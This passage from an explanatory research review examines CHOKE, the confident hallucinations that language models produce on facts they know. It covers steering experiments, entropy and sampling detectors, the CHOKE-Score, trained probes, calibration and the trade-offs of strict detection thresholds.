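The first token can therefore have a low probability even when there is broad agreement about the answer, and the reverse is also possible. The safest evidence that confident errors exist comes from cases that score as certain on every measure, as the examples from the tuned Llama and Mistral do.

### Does the model know the answer?

The knowledge test also depends on the prompt. Simhi and colleagues repeated it on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with different temperatures, answer lengths, numbers of samples and worked examples. On average, two versions put 92% to 94% of the questions in the same category. Without any worked examples, agreement with the other versions fell to about 80%.

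Some of that drop may be due to format, since a model with no examples to copy is less likely to produce an exact match in five tokens. But the altered prompts in the CHOKE experiments also have fewer examples than the knowledge test, and a model that answers correctly after three examples may know the fact less firmly than the word "knows" implies.

To check the label in another way, the researchers used steering, which changes a model's activations (the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer) while it runs. They averaged the activations for a set of correct answers and for a set of hallucinations, and took the difference as a direction that leads from error toward truth. They then added it to the model's activations on new questions:

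*E*′ = *E* + *α*(*F* − *H*).

Here *E* is the original activation, *F* and *H* are the average activations for factual answers and hallucinations, and *α*, which was 5 in the main experiment, sets the strength of the change. The researchers made the change in 48 attention heads, components that move information between tokens. They chose the heads whose activations best separated right answers from wrong ones.

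The steering direction is an average over hundreds of questions, so it can't supply the fact that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean. If steering produces the right answer, the model presumably had the information already. Steering should therefore work better on errors despite knowledge than on errors from ignorance, and it did. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of errors from ignorance, depending on the model and the prompt. On Natural Questions, it corrected 7% to 23% and 2% to 7%, respectively. At least 93% of correct answers stayed correct.

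This is good evidence that the two groups differ in what the model can retrieve, but weaker evidence about why the errors happen. When a model has given the right answer six times out of six, that answer may still be a close second under the altered prompt, and a small push in almost any direction might restore it. A comparison with a random direction of the same size would have tested this, but *HACK* doesn't report one. *HACK* also computed a separate direction for each group, so the two groups did not receive the same treatment.

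Steering failed to correct about 80% or more of the errors on known questions, partly because the setting was gentle. In a small trial on Llama, steering a different component corrected 32% of these errors but also spoiled about 15% of the correct answers. Steering also corrected a small share of the errors from ignorance, though in theory it should correct none. Simhi and colleagues mention earlier work showing that models can store a fact and still consistently fail to state it, so some questions in the "ignorance" group probably belong in the known group.

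The steering results also don't show whether CHOKE is a distinct kind of error, because the researchers applied steering to all hallucinations despite knowledge and did not report results for confident and hesitant ones separately.

Two other teams have looked for types of hallucination in a model's internal activations. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (*Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?*, 2025) trained a classifier to identify the types and found differences between them. That fits the idea of distinct kinds, but a classifier can also separate the two ends of a continuous scale. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, 2026) found one class of hallucinations whose activations largely overlap with those of correct answers, and another whose activations form separate clusters. They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather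 than whether its answer is true.

If CHOKE errors belong to the overlapping class, Mistral may retrieve "mutation" in much the same way as it retrieves "genetic drift", with different prompts triggering different associations. "Overriding known evidence" would then be misleading, since it suggests that the right answer was active but was outweighed. The overlap can't be complete, however, because probes are fairly good at distinguishing correct answers from hallucinations despite knowledge.

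## What do they imply for uncertainty-based detection, and what catches them?

In the first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues ran three uncertainty detectors on hallucinations despite knowledge and counted the errors that each one let through. One detector used the probability of the first token. Another used predictive entropy, which is the average surprise of several sampled answers. For *L* answers *l*₁ to *l*ₗ, the formula is

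PE ≈ −(1/*L*) Σᵢ log *p*(*l*ᵢ).

Unlike semantic entropy, this doesn't group the answers by meaning. The last detector, called sampling, looks at how many of the sampled answers differ:

1 − |*U*|/|*S*|,

where |*S*| is the number of samples and |*U*| is the number of different answers among them. Ten identical answers score 0.9 and ten different ones score 0. (The paper calls this an uncertainty score, but it goes up as the answers agree, so it really measures certainty.)

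All three detectors missed a notable share of the errors in all six models. Sampling did worst, possibly because it is a crude measure. It treats "mutation" and "a mutation" as different answers, and with ten samples its score can take only ten values.

The token probability result repeats an earlier one. An error that passes the probability cut-off is a CHOKE case by definition, so the share of errors this detector missed is the same as the share that counted as certain. The results for sampling and predictive entropy are new, although both scores depend on the same output probabilities.

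### The CHOKE-Score

A detector can do well on hallucinations in general and still miss most of the confident ones. To make this visible, Simhi and colleagues proposed a score that counts only CHOKE cases. *HACK*, where it goes by the name CM-Score, gives the formula as

|*M* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|.

Here *C* is the set of CHOKE cases and *M* is the set of hallucinations that a method mitigates. A score of 1 means the method mitigated every CHOKE case.

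The three certainty measures sometimes class different errors as certain, so the score has two forms. The strict form counts only errors that all three measures class as certain, and the flexible form counts errors that at least one does.

Suppose a model makes ten errors on known questions.

| | Errors |
|---|---|
| **Certain by probability** | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| **Certain by probability difference** | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
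| **Certain by semantic entropy** | 1, 2, 6 |
| **Withheld by the detector** | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

The detector withholds eight of the ten errors, but it does worse on the certain ones. Only errors 1 and 2 count as certain on all three measures, and it catches one of them, for a strict score of 0.5. Errors 1 to 6 count as certain on at least one measure, and it catches four, for a flexible score of 0.67.

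### Prompts, certainty scores and probes

*HACK* uses the score to compare prompting, certainty-based methods and trained probes as mitigations. One prompting method asks the model to reflect on its answer, and the other, known as null-shot prompting, refers it to examples that don't exist. The certainty-based methods are again sampling and predictive entropy.

Their standard probe is a logistic regression. It takes a list of activations *h* and computes

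P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))).

The activations come from the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to. The researchers read it at the last token in the 15th layer, which gives roughly 4,000 numbers for models of this size. Training finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate hallucinations from correct answers. The researchers trained on half of the data and tested on the other half.

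The researchers also trained a CHOKE-tuned probe. It works the same way, but they repeated CHOKE cases in its training data to raise their share to 65%.

On Natural Questions, the tuned probe did best, with the highest CHOKE-Scores, followed by the standard probe, the certainty methods and prompting. The certainty methods detected hallucinations in general well but did much worse on CHOKE cases, while the standard probe did only a little worse on them. Results on TriviaQA were similar. Prompting's rank is somewhat uncertain because those methods ran only on the instruction-tuned models, while the other averages cover all six models.

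The published abstract of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* says that Simhi and colleagues found a probing method that beats existing ones on CHOKE. The tuned probe beat existing methods by 1% to 5%, which the researchers call "slight gains", and they say that mitigating these cases remains an open problem. Most of the advantage over certainty scores seems to come from using a probe at all, and little from the extra CHOKE cases.

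Even the small gain from tuning might partly come from the mix of training data. If CHOKE cases made up 65% of all the examples, at most 35% were correct answers, and a logistic regression trained on that mix will lean toward predicting an error. Take an answer that a probe trained on equal numbers would give a 40% chance of being wrong. A probe trained on 65% errors would put it at about 55%, so a detector with a cut-off of 50% would now withhold it. Such a probe catches more CHOKE cases because it withholds more answers of every kind. (This wouldn't apply if the 65% refers only to the hallucinations in the mix.)

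The CHOKE-Score doesn't measure this problem because it leaves out correct answers, so a detector that withheld everything would get a perfect score. Simhi and colleagues also report accuracy on correct answers, and a reader needs both numbers to judge a method.

Correct answers are also far more common than CHOKE cases, so even a decent detector can withhold more correct answers than wrong ones. By the earlier estimate for Natural Questions, Mistral would get 908 of 1,000 known questions right and 92 wrong, 36 of them with high certainty. A detector that classified 80% of each group correctly would catch about 74 errors, including 29 CHOKE cases, but it would also withhold 182 correct answers.

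### Is the test fair to certainty scores?

The low scores of the certainty methods can be criticized as a result of how CHOKE errors are selected, just as a thermometer would miss infected patients who were chosen for having no fever. An error counts as CHOKE only if it scores high on certainty, so a detector that used the same measure and cut-off would get a CHOKE-Score of exactly zero, whatever the errors were like.

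Sampling and predictive entropy are closely related to the measures that selected the cases, though not identical to them. When ten samples agree in meaning, semantic entropy is low, and sampling will usually produce few different answers too. In the first version, Simhi and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that such methods "are expected to struggle with high-certainty hallucinations". They reply that the methods keep missing these errors whichever measure or cut-off is used. That is a good reason not to expect another score of the same sort to solve the problem, but it is weak evidence that these errors differ in kind from others.

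The probe's performance dropped only slightly on CHOKE cases. Activations can also carry information about certainty, but if the probe had relied only on that, its performance should have dropped sharply. The small drop suggests that the activations contain some information about correctness that the certainty scores miss.

The probe had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of labeled answers, while the certainty methods needed only a cut-off. It may have learned which kinds of question a given model tends to get wrong. A separate experiment in *HACK* is somewhat reassuring, because probes trained on errors from one type of prompt lost less than five points when tested on errors from another type. But the questions came from the same datasets, so we don't know how well these probes would work on new subjects. A probe trained on a general dataset also did worse than one trained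 on the model's own errors, so each model may need its own labeled data.

### Calibration and the cost of a strict threshold

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors, so CHOKE cases alone don't prove bad calibration. Judging calibration also requires counting the correct answers.

The first version contains enough numbers for a rough check of overconfidence. In the child setting on TriviaQA, about 20% of Mistral's 691 errors, or about 138, scored above the cut-off of 0.5. Correct answers scored higher overall, so at least 20% of the 18,916 correct ones, or about 3,780, must also have scored above it. At least 96% of the answers above the cut-off were therefore right, so these numbers show little sign of serious overconfidence at probabilities of 0.5 and up.

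This figure makes Mistral look more accurate than it is, because it covers only questions the model knows. Mistral never gave the right answer to almost a third of the TriviaQA questions, and including those would add many more errors. Calibration depends on all of a model's answers, and the CHOKE experiments leave out most of the wrong ones, so CHOKE cases can't settle whether a model is well calibrated.

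CHOKE limits how much a threshold can guarantee. To block the wrong answer "hydrogen gas" at 0.98, a detector must also block every correct answer that scores lower. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) estimate how many correct answers are lost to this sort of strictness. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers, or 390 of the 750 correct answers in a set of 1,000 questions.

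With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROCs on realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses depend on their simulated data, but the example shows how a well-calibrated model can still be hard to filter.

Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole trade-off between errors and correct answers lost. They argue that a new method should preserve more correct answers at the same error rate, since any method can reduce errors by withholding more answers. The CHOKE-tuned probe needs a similar test of whether it catches more CHOKE cases than the standard probe when both withhold the same number of correct answers.

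They also cite CHOKE as evidence that models often lack the internal information to tell truth from error. The CHOKE papers are an awkward source for that claim because they measured certainty from the models' outputs, and when Simhi and colleagues looked inside the models, the probe worked better.

### What a probe learns to predict

A detector that reads a model's activations can still miss these errors. Semantic entropy is slow to compute because it requires several samples for each question, so one shortcut is to train a probe to predict it from the activations of a single answer. Such a probe should miss the same confident wrong answers that semantic entropy misses, because entropy is its training target.

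| | Semantic entropy | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| **"Genetic drift", given consistently** | Low | Right |
| **"Mutation", given consistently** | Low | Wrong |
| **A different wrong birthday each time** | High | Wrong |

A perfect entropy probe would give "genetic drift" and "mutation" the same low score, so the detector would pass both. Training a probe on correctness pushes it to separate them, but it can do so only if the activations differ in a way it can learn.

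Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, use activations without any training. They sample ten answers, take a vector of middle-layer activations for each, and measure how much the vectors differ in direction. The score ranges from 1, when all ten point the same way, to 10, when they are all at right angles to each other and equal in magnitude. It is a rough count of the different meanings among the answers.

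The AUROC of Wang and colleagues' score ranged from 0.70 to 0.86 on four datasets with older Llama and Mistral models. On average, the score beat semantic entropy by less than one point, as we might expect if both mostly measure disagreement between samples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations can also occur when uncertainty is low. If Mistral keeps answering "mutation" with similar activations, their score will be low too.

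Training probes on correctness looks more promising. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) found that a light probe on a single answer could match expensive methods that need many samples, with up to 100 times less computation. The tests included open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes also worked on text from other models, using the activations of a smaller open model that processed the text. This is useful because companies rarely give outsiders access to their models' activations. But a smaller model's activations may not reveal why the original model made an error, and the study doesn't report results for CHOKE cases.

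Output probabilities may still help detect some errors. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, a 2026 conference paper on Qwen and Llama models, found that 16% to 47% of hallucinations in tuned models occurred when the right answer had a substantial share of the probability, counting different wordings of the same answer together. The rate rose with model size. A detector could look for a strong competing answer in such cases. It would not find one in the "hydrogen gas" case, where all the alternatives together had a probability of 0.02.

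### Which errors do detectors miss?

Kim and colleagues tested 14 detection methods on Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They tracked three kinds of wrong answers: semantic illusions, which some rephrasing corrects; confabulations, which no rephrasing corrects; and answers in which the model expresses doubt. They labeled the errors twice. The second time, one of the labeling prompts invited the model to say "I don't know", which moved most confabulations into the third group. The detection methods did not use these extra labeling prompts.

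The table gives the average share of errors that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed.

| | No invitation to express doubt | With an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic illusions** | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| **Confabulations** | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| **Expressed doubt** | 22.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors were best at finding errors where the model had expressed doubt, which readers could most easily notice themselves. When the model had a chance to admit ignorance, the detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained. Kim and colleagues warn that a single overall score can make a detector look good when it mostly finds expressed doubt. Results varied widely between methods, though, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points.

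Semantic illusions are the closest match to CHOKE, since in both the model can produce the right answer. The detectors caught about two-thirds of them. That rate can't be applied to CHOKE, because semantic illusions include errors with widely scattered samples, which CHOKE excludes. But at least in the first column, errors don't seem much harder to detect when the model can answer correctly, so the difficulty with CHOKE probably comes from the model's high certainty.

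The same study found that methods using internal activations detected confabulations better than they detected semantic illusions, so it doesn't directly support the idea that probes are especially good at finding errors on known questions. *HACK* is still the main evidence for that.

### Asking again and looking it up

If certainty under one prompt is misleading, a system could ask the question in other ways and compare the answers. These studies did not test this as a CHOKE detector, but judging from how the cases arise, it would probably work.

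The model reliably answers these questions correctly under a plain prompt, so asking again without the school-project text should almost always produce an answer that contradicts the wrong one. Switching to another elaborate prompt would work less well, because many confident errors recur across such prompts.

In real use, it is also harder to know what to remove from a prompt. A child's school project is irrelevant to a genetics question, but a patient's age or a user's country may change the right answer. Disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. A majority vote might help with CHOKE, since the model answers reliably under plain prompts, but it would fail on many semantic illusions, where only a small minority of paraphrases produce the right answer.

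Checking an answer against an outside source doesn't rely on the model's certainty. It could also catch confident errors that rephrasing can't correct because the model doesn't know the answer. Kim and colleagues found that methods using external knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, while the other methods corrected almost none. These methods also flagged the different types of error at similar rates. The low correction rate suggests that retrieval often failed to supply the missing fact or the model failed to use it.

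Yona and colleagues want models to search when their confidence is low. That saves time on easy questions, but the system would skip the search in CHOKE cases, where confidence is high. They also propose that models express doubt in words when they are internally uncertain, which would miss CHOKE cases for the same reason. They accept that confident errors would remain and say that only more knowledge can fix those, but in a CHOKE case the model can already produce the right answer. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, it would be safer to check a source however confident the model is.
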